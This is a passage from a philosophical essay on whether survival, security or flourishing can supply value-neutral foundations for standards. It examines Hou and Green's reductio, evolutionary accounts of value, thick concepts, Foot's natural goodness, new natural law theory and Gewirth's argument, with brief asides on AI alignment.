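Hou and Green defend the list by trying to show that denying it leads to an absurd result (*reductio ad absurdum*). They argue that if people valued the opposite of any of the five, humans would die out and nobody would be left to value anything. Valuing extinction would therefore mean "valuing non-valuing", which they call a contradiction.

Someone who wants humanity to die out isn't contradicting themselves. They would be if they claimed both to value a thing and not to value it at all, but what they value now is that there be no valuers later. Similarly, a committee can coherently vote to dissolve itself, because it still exists when it votes. If the wish for extinction came true, nobody would be around to welcome it, but a man who makes a will also wants something he won't be there to welcome.

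The *reductio* has another weakness. People can deny that humanity ought to survive without thinking that it ought to die out, since they may think that neither is required. This indifference would not be contradictory even if valuing extinction were.

The arguments for the other values add the causal claims that people who lived in isolation would lose their supply chains, and that people who sought falsehoods would soon drink poison or walk off cliffs. These claims are plausible, but they show only that certain ways of living are fatal. The claim about falsehoods also supports valuing truth only where error is dangerous, and a false belief about a distant galaxy, or a comforting one about the afterlife, need not endanger anybody.

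Wanting humanity to die out can still conflict in practice with a person's other wishes. Most people who said they wanted this would also want things that only living people can have, such as happiness for their grandchildren, so they have a good reason to give up one wish or the other. A person with no such attachments doesn't have that reason.

### Higher values, other people and acceptable risk

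Some people rank other things above survival. A hunger striker may die for a cause, and groups have made similar choices. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and had almost died out by the twenty-first century. They knew their way of life would end without converts, but they kept the rule. Hou and Green can reply that their values apply to humanity, which could survive the Shakers' celibacy because other people had children. A hunger striker also usually hopes that others will live to benefit from the cause. This answers the objection that such people refute the first premise, but it does not make survival the most important value, since a novelist who needs oxygen to write may still care more about the novel than about living another year.

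The reply also depends on whose survival is meant. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) describes societies that sacrificed elderly people to save resources for those more likely to keep the group going. It claims that a strict ban on such practices would have led to extinction in those conditions. Even if that is true, it explains why the practices lasted, not whether they were right. But the example does show that a group's survival can conflict with the survival of its members.

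This ambiguity affects even the village example. If X is the survival of the species, the first premise is true, but the species will survive whether or not the council closes the well. If X is each villager's own survival, the premise gives each villager a reason to stay alive, but the councillor, who drinks imported water, can accept this and still do nothing. A defender can reply that each villager's life is the condition of everything she cares about, and that what she cares about matters as much as what the councillor cares about. Both claims seem right, but the second is a moral premise about equality, and the argument depends mainly on it. Alan Gewirth tried to derive a premise of this kind from what any agent must accept.

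It is also unclear how safe people must be before their survival is secure. Shue realised that no society can guard against every danger, so he limited the guarantee to threats that are "common, or ordinary, and serious but remediable". Suppose the council could fit a filter that would still leave one villager in ten thousand to die of arsenic. A better filter would save that villager too, but would use up the money for the school. A chemist can measure the arsenic and a statistician can estimate the deaths, but the council cannot determine from these figures alone which filter is good enough. Jonas's rule that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity does not clearly settle even the largest cases, because almost any powerful technology carries some tiny risk of human extinction.

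Hou and Green call the difficulty of applying general values "a challenge, not an impossibility". Vague standards have clear cases, such as a well that kills everyone who drinks from it daily. But the clear cases are the ones where people already agree about how much risk is too much.

### What evolution can explain

Evolutionary theory offers another account of why survival might be special. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to how organisms maintain themselves. A thirsty animal looks for water, whereas a river does nothing to refill itself in a drought. Organisms constantly rebuild their own parts, and they die if this process stops. Heylighen counts whatever helps the process as positive and whatever hinders it as negative, and he thinks value began with this distinction.

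Natural selection then produced what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a dangerous option before it kills the organism. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits out a bitter, poisonous berry. Human feelings, beliefs and social norms are more elaborate selectors of the same kind.

This is a plausible account of where preferences come from, but it does not establish which preferences anyone should act on. Heylighen traces wars, coups and the desire for power to the competition that natural selection creates. If promoting an organism's fitness were enough to make something good, a warlord's cruelty would be good whenever it helped him have more surviving children. Heylighen also concludes that large language models have only acquired preferences, not inherent values, because they do not maintain themselves, and that they therefore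 have no drive to dominate people. He accepts that they could still do harm while pursuing a user's goals. Even if he is right about their motives, someone has to decide which preferences they should acquire.

Natural selection favours survival only insofar as it helps organisms reproduce. Elżanowski (2024), in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that organisms will disturb their own bodily balance if doing so leaves more offspring. He separates biological values, which in most species only an outside observer could recognise, from the subjective values of animals that have good and bad experiences. For those animals, pleasure is an end in itself, and humans can pursue it, or choose other goals, even if they have fewer children as a result. He quotes the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who asked in 1944 how a sequence of neutral facts could ever produce value, and he admits that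 nobody knows how events in the brain produce experiences that feel good or bad. Even if we knew, we would still have to work out what people ought to do about one another's pain.

Other philosophers use evolution to cast doubt on values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the strategy with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. A woman believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she has lost her justification for it. Debunkers think natural selection resembles the pill, because it gave people whatever values helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some, including Joyce and Sharon Street, apply this argument to moral or normative beliefs in general. Others target narrower views, such as egoism,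 retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

Belief in the value of survival is an obvious target for evolutionary debunking. Natural selection would have given people a strong wish to live even if survival were worth nothing, so the fact that nearly everyone has this wish is weak evidence that survival is good. The first premise of the precondition argument, that the dead cannot value anything, would be true however humans had evolved. The debunker challenges the further belief that what people do with their lives is worth securing.

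David Enoch replies by assuming that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards surviving and towards approving of whatever helped them survive, so on this assumption their values would be roughly correct, and not by coincidence. The reply may entitle people to keep believing that survival is good, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts it, because it starts from that assumption. Street concludes instead that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. On her view, survival can matter because people care about it, and creatures with a different evolutionary history might have had different values and been right to have them.

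If a global debunking argument, the most ambitious kind, succeeded, developers could not know what values to give an AI system. Dale and Saad note that telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would not help, because choosing that instruction is itself a normative judgment. They consider global debunking arguments the least plausible, since people may have better reason to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

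*Position* (2026), a workshop paper on AI alignment, makes a more selective argument. It claims that evolved human values served short-term survival and tribal cohesion but are poorly suited to large technological societies. It therefore opposes aligning AI with the sum of people's preferences and proposes competence as the aim, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. But the history of these values is a reason against them only if values should be judged by whether they help large societies survive and flourish, and the paper needs a separate argument for that.

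## Flourishing, and words that describe and evaluate at once

A village can have clean water, full granaries and a growing population and still be a miserable place to live. Philippa Foot argued in "Euthanasia" (1977) that merely continuing to exist, even without suffering, is not a good. She thought a life is good for the person living it only if it contains a minimum of basic human goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) quotes her examples, including the support of a family or community, hopes for the future and being able to lie down to rest at night. Hou and Green's five values are also meant to support flourishing.

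Flourishing has an advantage over survival as a basis for standards, since hardly anyone needs an argument that flourishing is good. But this may be because calling a life flourishing already means calling it good. If so, anyone who starts from flourishing starts with a normative claim and still has to show how descriptive facts could support it.

The word "flourishing" also describes, because the facts limit what can count as flourishing, even if they don't fully determine it. In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), Foot imagined a man who thinks it is a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour. She argued that nobody could understand this as a moral view unless he connected the clasping with some human good or harm. It would be just as hard to understand the claim that a woman was flourishing because she clasped her hands this often, unless, say, she was recovering from a stroke.

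### Thick concepts

Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) for concepts that describe and evaluate at once, such as treachery, brutality and courage. He thought they were both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". The brutality of an act usually gives someone a reason not to do it, but whether the act is brutal depends on what happened. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "ought", evaluate with little or no description. A selfish act must involve putting oneself before others, whereas a bad act could be almost anything. Some concepts are hard to classify as thick or thin. Samuel Scheffler's examples include well-being, which is close to flourishing.

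Foot thought thick concepts could bridge the is-ought gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, she claimed that one cannot consistently accept that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect and deny that it is rude. "Rude" seems to condemn an act, much as "bad" does, so the description seems to entail an evaluation.

R. M. Hare replied that arguments of this form prove too much. His own example used an ethnic slur, but the word "lewd" makes the same point. If an overt sexual display is lewd by definition, and anything lewd is bad in some way, then anyone who notices an overt sexual display must think it is bad in some way. Yet many people see nothing wrong with such displays, and they aren't contradicting themselves. They may refuse to use the word "lewd", or use it ironically. Foot could answer that refusing to use a word doesn't make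 it false, since a dried plum is a prune whatever people call it. But this answer supports only the step from the display to "lewd". Hare's opponents also need the step from "lewd" to "bad", which a person who dislikes prudishness will reject.

Hare also gave an example about rudeness itself, which Putnam (2004) retells in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. A boy spat in a classmate's face, and the classmate quietly hit him. The teacher called the punch rude. Later the classmate told the boy, with a grin, "I will grant you that, it was rude." Hare concluded that a person can accept that an act is rude without thinking any worse of it. Putnam offers a better explanation, that the classmate thought rudeness was bad but that the other boy had deserved it. The remark that rudeness is sometimes right is worth making only because rudeness normally counts against an act.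 There is no such reason to remark that going to a restaurant is sometimes right.

### Whether the two sides come apart

Hare thought that a thick concept has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, and that people can separate them. Simon Blackburn agrees, partly for moral reasons. He thinks that people who call grown women "cute" are responding with admiration or envy to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. He argues that a critic needs to be able to say that a woman has this appearance but that it is no reason to admire her, which would be impossible if the description and the admiration were inseparable.

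John McDowell and Hilary Putnam deny that the descriptive part of such a word can always be separated from the evaluative part. Putnam rejects Hare's suggestion that "cruel" describes an act as causing deep suffering and adds that the act is wrong. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person into debauchery to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be extremely cruel, even if she never feels obvious pain. Margaret Little adds that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a painful spinal tap is not. It is hard to say what the cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel".

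McDowell turned this difficulty into an argument, which works as follows for "cruel":

1. Suppose that a purely descriptive part of the concept settles which acts are cruel, and the evaluative part merely adds disapproval. Then an outsider who had no understanding of the disapproval could still learn to pick out cruel acts, including new ones.
2. No such outsider could do this.
3. Therefore, no purely descriptive part of the concept settles which acts are cruel.

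The outsider in McDowell's argument is unusual because she can't even imagine what it would be like to share the locals' views. Williams thought that an anthropologist could learn to use the word "chaste" as the locals do without sharing their views about sex, provided that she could imagine sharing them.

The argument does not prove that description and evaluation are inseparable. In an analysis set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that a courageous act is, roughly, one that is good because the person accepts harm or risk for the sake of goods that outweigh it. This definition uses only the thin concept "good" and ordinary descriptions. An outsider who knew the definition still couldn't pick out courageous acts, because he wouldn't know which goals are good enough to justify the risk. Hare and Blackburn could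 therefore be right that description and evaluation are distinct, even if McDowell is right about the outsider.

For someone who wants to base standards on flourishing, it matters less whether the descriptive and evaluative parts are distinct than whether the descriptive part alone determines who is flourishing. Elstein and Hurka's kind of analysis doesn't help with this. On such an analysis, a flourishing life might be one rich in worthwhile activities and relationships, but "worthwhile" is an evaluative word.

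### Evaluation outside the meaning

Pekka Väyrynen suggests, more radically, that words like "cruel" and "lewd" describe, and that speakers usually take the evaluation for granted when they use them. In an example from Matti Eklund that supports this view, a man says that last year's carnival was fun but not lewd, and that he hopes it will be lewd next year. He seems to be using the word literally, but he obviously doesn't think lewdness is bad.

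Other examples are harder for Väyrynen. It sounds very odd to say that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel but not in any way bad for being cruel. This is easy to explain if "bad" is part of what "cruel" means, but Väyrynen can explain it too, because people nearly always disapprove of cruelty and expect others to do so. In their experimental study *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, Willemsen and Reuter (2020) found that the evaluation conveyed by such words is harder to cancel than an ordinary conversational hint. Someone who answers an invitation with "I have to work" suggests that he can't come, but he can cancel that suggestion by adding that he will come anyway. The finding counts against the view that the evaluation is just a hint of this kind, which Blackburn has sometimes seemed to hold. Väyrynen can accept the finding because he has a different mechanism in mind.

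If Väyrynen is right about "flourishing" as well, a claim that someone is flourishing could be purely descriptive, but deriving a standard from it would still require a bridge principle. The evaluation would come from what speakers assume, so a listener who didn't share the assumption could agree that the villagers were flourishing and ask what was good about that.

### An outsider in the village

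McDowell's outsider helps us compare survival, security and flourishing. Suppose he visits the village with the poisoned well. He knows all the natural sciences and can study as many examples as he likes, but he can't share or even imagine the villagers' evaluations. The villagers show him which of their neighbours count as surviving, secure or flourishing, then ask him to classify people he hasn't met.

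The outsider should do well with survival. He can check for a heartbeat, breathing and brain activity, and he needn't care about the results. He and the villagers may hesitate over a patient whose brain has stopped working but whose heart beats with the help of a machine, and some of the villagers' disagreement may be about what matters in a life. But such cases are rare. If the villagers meant survival in Jonas's sense, as the continuation of "genuine" human life, he would do much worse.

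The outsider would have mixed results with security. He could count stabbings and poisonings, and learn that a surgeon's cut isn't considered an attack, perhaps because the patient agreed to it. But Shue's list of threats includes murder and assault, and as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* notes, calling a killing a murder seems to evaluate it. To tell an assault from a lawful arrest, he would need to know what the villagers think justifies force. He could avoid this by using a narrower measure, such as the number of violent deaths each year.

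The outsider would soon be unable to tell who is flourishing. Suppose he meets a nun who has given up marriage and property, a rich merchant with no friends, and a novelist who is ruining her health to finish a book. He can measure their blood pressure and ask how satisfied they are, but he can't tell whether the nun's celibacy is a loss or an achievement, or whether the book is worth the novelist's health. The villagers might disagree about this too, but they would understand what they were disagreeing about. International surveys of flourishing score people on a fixed list of questions, and the outsider could calculate these scores as well as anyone. But someone must first choose the questions, and that choice depends on a view about which things make a life go well.

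This test can wrongly count a word as evaluative because, as Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context*, a word can resist definition in other terms for reasons unrelated to evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives the example of pain. It may be impossible to say what all creatures' pains have in common without using the word "pain", but this doesn't make "pain" an evaluative word. Evolutionary fitness is similar, since what makes a cactus fit is nothing like what makes a wolf fit. So the outsider's failure is evidence that "flourishing" is evaluative, but a defender could reply that flourishing is a complicated natural fact about living things, which the outsider tried to learn in the wrong way. Foot and her student Michael Thompson developed the best version of this reply.

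### Thompson on life forms

Thompson's theory begins with sentences like "Bobcats have four legs". This doesn't mean that all bobcats have four legs, since some have lost one, or even that most do. Thompson showed that it doesn't mean "most" by combining such sentences. From "Bobcats have four legs" and "Bobcats have sharp teeth", it follows that bobcats have four legs and sharp teeth. If we kept adding such truths, we could eventually reach a description so complete that no actual bobcat has ever matched it, yet it would still be true of "the bobcat".

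Philosophers call such sentences Aristotelian categoricals. Together, they describe a life form, the way a certain kind of living thing characteristically lives. Thompson claims that we need them to recognise anything as alive. An animal that swallows something is eating only if it is taking in what normally nourishes its kind. Otherwise, it has merely taken in material that happened to keep it going.

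The same is true of growth. A puddle grows when rain falls into it, but its growth can't go wrong. A fern grows by dividing its own cells, and a botanist needs some idea of how ferns normally develop to distinguish this from growth caused by blight. So according to Thompson, even a plain description of a living thing draws on a standard that the living thing may fail to meet.

### Foot on natural defect

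In *Natural Goodness*, Foot (2001) uses these standards to explain moral goodness. She uses "natural goodness" for a kind of goodness that belongs only to living things and their parts and activities. According to her definition, quoted in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, an individual has this goodness because of how it relates to the life form of its species. Geach had argued that the noun supplies the standard in "good knife", and Foot finds a similar standard in "good oak", although nobody made oaks for a purpose. Her argument has the same four steps for plants, animals and people.

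| Step | Oak | Wolf | Human being |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the kind lives | Oaks have deep, sturdy roots | Wolves hunt in packs | People make promises and rely on them |
| What this does in its life | The roots hold up a tall, heavy tree | The pack catches prey that one wolf could not | Promises let people cooperate without force |
| What the individual is like | This oak has shallow roots | This wolf eats with the pack but never joins the hunt | This man breaks his word whenever it suits him |
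| Conclusion | Its roots are defective | It is defective as a wolf | His will is defective |

The second step is needed because being unusual is not enough to make something defective. Blue tits have a patch of blue on their heads, but Foot thinks that a blue tit without one has no defect if it can live just as well. The judgments also concern the life of the species, not one animal's luck. Levy (2009) explains that a slow deer is defective even if, one day, the swift deer runs into a trap and the slow one doesn't. A defect need not harm the individual that has it. A honeybee that doesn't dance to show the others where food is may be healthy, but its hive will suffer.

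Foot recognises that human beings differ from other living things because they can choose how to live. She writes that other animals go for the good thing they see, while "human beings go for what they see as good". Moral judgments therefore concern how well people respond to reasons, and vices are defects in this ability. On this view, we blame a treacherous man, but not an oak with shallow roots or the sapling that kills its parent in Hume's example, because only the man has a defect of will.

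Foot held that human good is different from the good of plants and animals, so although being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, choosing not to have them need not be a defective choice. Justice may even require people to give up their lives. She explicitly rejected the view, which critics often attribute to her, that virtue helps people survive and reproduce.

If Foot is right, "He has a defective will" is the same kind of judgment as "That oak has shallow roots and will fall over". The councillor who ignores the poisoned well would then have something wrong with him in much the same sense as the wolf that won't hunt.

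### Functions and natural selection

In modern biology, a trait's function is often defined as the effect it had in an organism's ancestors that led natural selection to preserve it. That effect need not be good for the organism. A peacock's tail attracts mates, but it also makes him easier for predators to see and catch. Selection will still favour the tail if the matings produce enough extra chicks.

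*Is Biology a Normative Science?* (McGinn 2020) describes more extreme possibilities. Sickly organisms might have more offspring than healthy ones, and pass on their sickliness. Biologists would then have to count the sickly organisms as more successful, even though these organisms would have less of what McGinn calls "the joy of life". Or intelligent animals might choose to have few young in order to care for them better, and selection would then work against intelligence. If functions come from selection, Foot can't assume that a creature whose parts all perform their functions is doing well. Selection is also unlikely to have made people as virtuous as possible.

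Foot replied that she was using "function" in a different sense, to mean the part a trait plays in the life of the species, which people can discover without knowing the trait's history. In the seventeenth century, long before Darwin, William Harvey discovered that the heart pumps blood. Her defenders add that biologists rely on Thompson's kind of judgment. To count an animal's offspring, for example, they must first know what reproduction is for that kind of animal. The philosopher Tim Lewens thinks that life forms are merely useful rules of thumb for biologists. Even if he is wrong, this defence shows only that biologists need some idea of how a species lives, which may not be enough to tell them what is good for its members.

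Suppose that in every generation selection keeps a few wolves that won't hunt, because freeloading is an advantage as long as it is rare. John Hare, the son of R. M. Hare, argues that there is no definite answer in that case to how common freeloading should be among wolves. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2* explains that he thinks Foot's judgments fit better with an older view of species, on which each has a fixed essence. Foot could still say that wolves live by hunting together, since freeloaders depend on the wolves that hunt. But parasites depend on their hosts without being defective for it, so dependence alone doesn't show that the freeloaders are defective wolves.

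### When cruelty is typical

Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which brings the mothers back into season sooner. This seems to be part of how lions live, and a lion that spared the cubs might have fewer young of his own. Nobody thinks lions are wicked, so this isn't a problem for Foot's view. But if anthropologists discovered that human beings characteristically raid their neighbours, and that raiding has always helped them feed their families, then on Foot's view a man who refused to raid would seem defective, like the wolf that won't hunt.

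Scott Woodcock presents this kind of problem as a dilemma for Foot. Either her theory endorses whatever is natural for human beings, even when it is morally terrible, or it rejects some of what is natural by a standard that does not come from natural norms. Jessy Jordan accepts that the theory needs a standard that doesn't come from what is empirically typical of human beings, but denies that this is a serious weakness. Thompson's judgments are not about what is typical. "Bobcats have four legs" could be true even if most bobcats had lost a leg in traps.

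Foot's defenders also point out that, for her, human nature bears on how people should reason and doesn't directly determine what they should do. A person who reasons well takes account of what human beings need, and his neighbours need to be safe from raids. This is a convincing reason not to raid them. But it depends on the judgment that his neighbours' needs should count in his reasoning, and observing human beings could not have established that. An observer could report that people care about their own families and raid others, and add nothing more. Foot agreed that we can't learn what good human reasoning is by observation.

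Her theory was meant to provide a standard of human good that explains why farming is a proper role and torturing is not. It can exclude torturing only if we already know that good human reasoning takes account of the victims.

### The wolf that can reason

McDowell does not dispute Foot's claim that virtue is connected with human nature, but in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) he doubts that facts about what a species needs can give anyone a reason to be virtuous. He imagines a wolf that acquires the ability to reason. The wolf knows that wolves need to hunt in packs, but now that it can think about what to do, it can consider lying around during the hunt and then taking its share of the meat. If someone tells it that wolves need to cooperate, it can agree and still ask why *it* should.

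"Wolves need to cooperate" doesn't entail that a particular wolf needs to, just as "Bobcats have four legs" doesn't entail that a particular bobcat has four. A wolf that skips the hunt can still eat well while the others do the work. The most that follows is that a wolf is defective if it doesn't cooperate. This is a formal standard, like the rule of etiquette in Foot's own 1972 paper, and the wolf may care about it as little as Foot's guest cared about writing in the third person.

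By 2001, Foot had an answer to the wolf's question, which she thought assumes a theory on which reasons must serve someone's desires or interests. Her friend Warren Quinn had objected that, on such theories, a person with cruel desires would be irrational not to pursue them efficiently. Foot suggested starting instead with what we recognise as good action and shaping the theory of reasons to fit. In her last essay, she discussed a farm boy from the Sudetenland whom the Nazis condemned to death because he refused to join the SS. He wrote to his family that he would rather die than stain his conscience. Foot thought that if a theory implies his choice was irrational, that counts against the theory.

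This is a strong reply to anyone who admires the farm boy and doubts whether he had a reason to refuse. It can't persuade the wolf, because it begins with a judgment about which choices are good. McDowell wouldn't expect it to. He thinks a good upbringing gives people a "second nature" that lets them recognise reasons someone without it would miss, and he doesn't think those reasons must convince everyone. But on his view, virtue's authority doesn't come from facts about the species that a person could appreciate without that upbringing.

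### Two ideas of flourishing

Someone who wants to use flourishing as a pre-normative value has two options. The first is to define it biologically. Arsenic damages the skin, nerves and organs, and a doctor who knows how human bodies normally work can establish that the villagers are in poor condition. The outsider could learn to do this too. But the councillor can accept the doctor's entire report and still ask why he should spend money on the villagers' health. The biological definition also leaves out a great deal, since a healthy prisoner in solitary confinement might meet it.

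The other option is a richer notion that includes friendship, justice and worthwhile work. It is much harder to agree that the well deprives people of a good life in this sense and still see no reason to close it. But the outsider couldn't apply this notion, and anyone who does apply it has already judged which activities are worthwhile and whose needs count. Foot's defenders disagree about what this means for her naturalism. Micah Lott thinks her theory leaves ethics independent of every non-ethical subject and is compatible with irreducible normative facts. Parisa Moosavi replies that the theory is still a form of naturalism, because it concerns what makes human beings good as living things of a certain kind. If Moosavi is right, flourishing in the rich sense may well be a natural fact, but people would still need evaluative judgment to recognise it.

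People can easily switch between the two notions without noticing. Suppose the council closes the well, and a year later a doctor finds that the villagers' organs are healthy again. The council announces that its work is done because the village is flourishing. The doctor's findings are evidence of flourishing only in the biological sense, but the council's conclusion requires flourishing in the richer sense.

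## Starting from the agent's point of view instead of from facts

McDowell's wolf can accept every fact about what wolves need and still ask why it should join the hunt. Some philosophers therefore accept the is-ought gap and start from a person deciding what to do instead of from facts about a species. They start there because anyone making a decision already treats some things as worth having.

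### Goods that nobody infers

Germain Grisez and John Finnis took this approach within the natural law tradition, which holds that people can use reason to discover standards of conduct that apply to everyone. Its most influential author, Thomas Aquinas, wrote that "good is to be done and pursued, and evil is to be avoided". In *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, Grisez (1965) rejects many readers' view that Aquinas meant people should compare an action with human nature, call it good if it fits, and deduce that they should do it. Grisez agrees with Hume that an action's fitting human nature doesn't imply that anyone ought to do it, and he thinks Aquinas knew this too.

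Grisez relies on a difference between two kinds of thinking. Someone who wants to know what the world is like must fit her beliefs to it. Someone who is deciding what to do thinks about something that doesn't exist yet and tries to make the world fit her thought. Suppose a villager notices that people tend to avoid poison. As an observer, she has only recorded a tendency. But when she wonders what to drink, she thinks of staying alive as something to aim at. According to Grisez, she doesn't infer this from the tendency, although she couldn't have understood it without inclinations and experience.

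Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, identify the basic goods by asking people why they do things, then asking the same about each answer. A man who enters a contest to win needs a further reason for wanting to win, such as what he could do with the prize, but if he goes to the doctor to get better, he needs no further reason to want to be healthy. These questions lead to seven kinds of basic good, one of which covers life, health and safety. Finnis's own list, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), is life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion.

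On this view it is self-evident that life is a good to pursue and protect. Anyone who understands the claim can see that it is true, without proving it from anything else. Grisez and colleagues argue that no one could prove it from facts, because sound reasoning never introduces what isn't in the premises. Prior abandoned that argument in 1960. Russell's amended version of Hume's law would give Grisez and colleagues a better argument, since a change of ideals could make "people ought to protect life" false while the facts stayed the same.

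### Pre-moral is not pre-normative

Finnis calls these first principles "pre-moral". As NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* explains, morality enters only when someone has to choose among the goods. "Pre-moral" differs from "pre-normative", however. Proponents of pre-normative values hope to describe survival without normative terms, but nobody could describe a basic good that way, because recognising life as a basic good already involves seeing a reason to protect it.

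Grisez points out that an act that saves a life can be wrong even though the life is good. Suppose a father steals another child's medicine to save his own child from arsenic poisoning. His child's life gives him a real reason to steal, which is why we understand the theft, but it doesn't settle whether he should. He needs a moral principle to settle that, and the theory's first one is to contribute to the flourishing of the whole community and never intentionally impede it. So someone who presents survival as a plain fact on which to build standards can't cite Finnis in support.

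A hermit in the village knows about the arsenic but keeps drinking from the well because he doesn't mind dying. Finnis and Grisez would think he is missing something good, but they can't prove it to him. They could try to show that denying the value of life has absurd consequences. Evolutionary debunking is also a problem for them, since they rely on how obvious the value of life seems.

Self-evidence also doesn't settle how much the council should spend on safety. McInerny (1980), in *The Principles of Natural Law*, complains that Grisez and Finnis deny any objective ranking among the basic goods. Finnis later allowed that life has a kind of priority as a precondition of the others. But when a council must choose between a better filter and a school, both options serve a basic good.

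### Taking the nature out of natural law

McInerny and some other natural lawyers think that this theory cuts ethics off from human nature. One of them, Henry Veatch, asked how natural law ethics could be anything but a search for the basis of morals in the facts of nature. Oderberg (2020), in *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law*, calls the theory "agent-centered" and his own approach "world-centered".

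These critics also doubt that the is-ought gap is a real obstacle. McInerny argues that if Joe weighs 250 pounds, and being overweight is unhealthy, then Joe ought to go on a diet. Grant, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and Natural Law Methodology*, replies that the argument needs another premise, which depends on the kind of "ought" McInerny wants. If the "ought" depends on Joe's desires, the fact that Joe wants to be healthy is enough. If it applies to Joe whatever he wants, the argument needs a normative premise, such as "People ought to look after their health".

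Veatch and Anthony Lisska try to find the "ought" inside human nature. They see human nature as a set of dispositions that develop towards certain ends, and they define "good" as such an end. Knowledge is then good by definition if people naturally tend towards it. Grant objects that this changes the meaning of "good". Calling something the end of a natural tendency is different from claiming that people ought to pursue it. Moving from the first claim to the second requires either a bridge principle or the kind of direct insight that Finnis and Grisez rely on.

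Grant also shows that the two sides are closer than they seem, because how people know that something is good is a separate question from why it is good. Life may be good for human beings because of what human beings are, even if nobody learns this by first studying human nature. Finnis and Grisez can therefore deny that anyone can derive the value of life from facts and still accept that facts about human nature metaphysically ground it. They still disagree with their critics about how to settle disputes. If a general claims that conquest is a basic good, Veatch can at least consult an account of human nature, though it may not support the answer he hopes for. Finnis can only ask the general to think again about what makes conquest worth pursuing.

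### Gewirth's argument

Grant imagines a doctor who wants to know how certain toxins affect the immune system and could secretly test them on her patients. If every "ought" depended on what would make *her* happy, it would be hard to explain why she ought not to. Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to show that anyone who acts at all, including this doctor, is committed to respecting other people. His argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains in detail, goes roughly as follows:

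1. I do X for purpose E.
2. E is good.
3. Freedom and well-being are goods that I need whatever my purposes are.
4. I must have both of them.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
6. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
7. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in step 2 means only that I think E is worth achieving, so a burglar can call his burglary good in this sense. Step 3 holds because I can't expect to achieve any purpose without some control over what I do and some basic resources. Gewirth includes life, health, food and shelter in basic well-being. He also counts protection from theft and broken promises, education, and income as parts of well-being that help people remain capable agents or become more capable.

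Each step of Gewirth's argument after the first is a judgment that I must supposedly make from my own point of view, and the judgment in step 2 is already evaluative. He therefore doesn't claim to derive rights from the fact that people act. Strictly, the conclusion is only that every rational agent must *accept* that all agents have rights. Gewirth thought this was enough in practice, because he held that anyone logically required to accept a duty really has it.

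These rights also require people to help those who can't secure freedom and well-being for themselves, as long as the helpers don't have to give up anything comparable. The councillor would lose far less by closing the well than the villagers would gain. If Gewirth is right, the callous councillor contradicts himself after all.

### From "I need" to "others ought"

The argument depends mostly on the move from step 4 to step 5. Gewirth supports it with a proof by contradiction, part of which appears in Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021). If I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone, then they may take them away, and so I may be without them. This contradicts what I have already accepted, that I must have them.

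The contradiction is only apparent. "I must have them" means that I need them for my purposes, while "they may take them away" means that nothing forbids other people from taking them. Two shipwrecked sailors may find a plank that will hold only one of them. Each needs the plank and will fight for it, but can consistently think that the other does nothing wrong by fighting for it too. MacIntyre made the related objection in *After Virtue* that needing something is very different from having a right to it.

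A defender could reply that the "ought" in step 5 is prudential, meaning that others ought not to interfere *as far as my purposes are concerned*. Gewirth describes the right in step 6 as prudential. But then step 7 should be prudential too. The councillor would have to accept that each villager needs clean water and will demand it for her own sake, but he can accept this without seeing any reason to provide it.

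*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) defends the argument by claiming that a prudent person must see herself as a "generic agent", who wants to succeed in her actions generally, not just in one project. This explains why a book collector should claim freedom and health instead of rare books. It is less clear why seeing herself this way should make her respect anyone else's claims, since two generic agents might still need the same plank to stay afloat.

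Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't require anyone to go on living. Deryck Beyleveld explains that it relies on the principle that if I need something to achieve E, I ought to pursue it "or give up E". The hermit can give up his purposes. While he has any, he must claim a right that others not kill him, but he need not take care of himself unless his death would do disproportionate harm to other agents. Gewirth's argument thus requires every agent to claim survival from others, but not to want it.

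### Standards built into agency

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard pointed out the gap in arguments of this kind. Consistency might force me to admit that your purposes give you reasons, but it wouldn't force me to share those reasons. Her own argument begins with the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they draw on some conception of who they are, such as a parent or a doctor. They need such a conception only because they are human, that is, creatures who act on reasons. So Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity. She adds that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, and that we must therefore value the humanity of others too.

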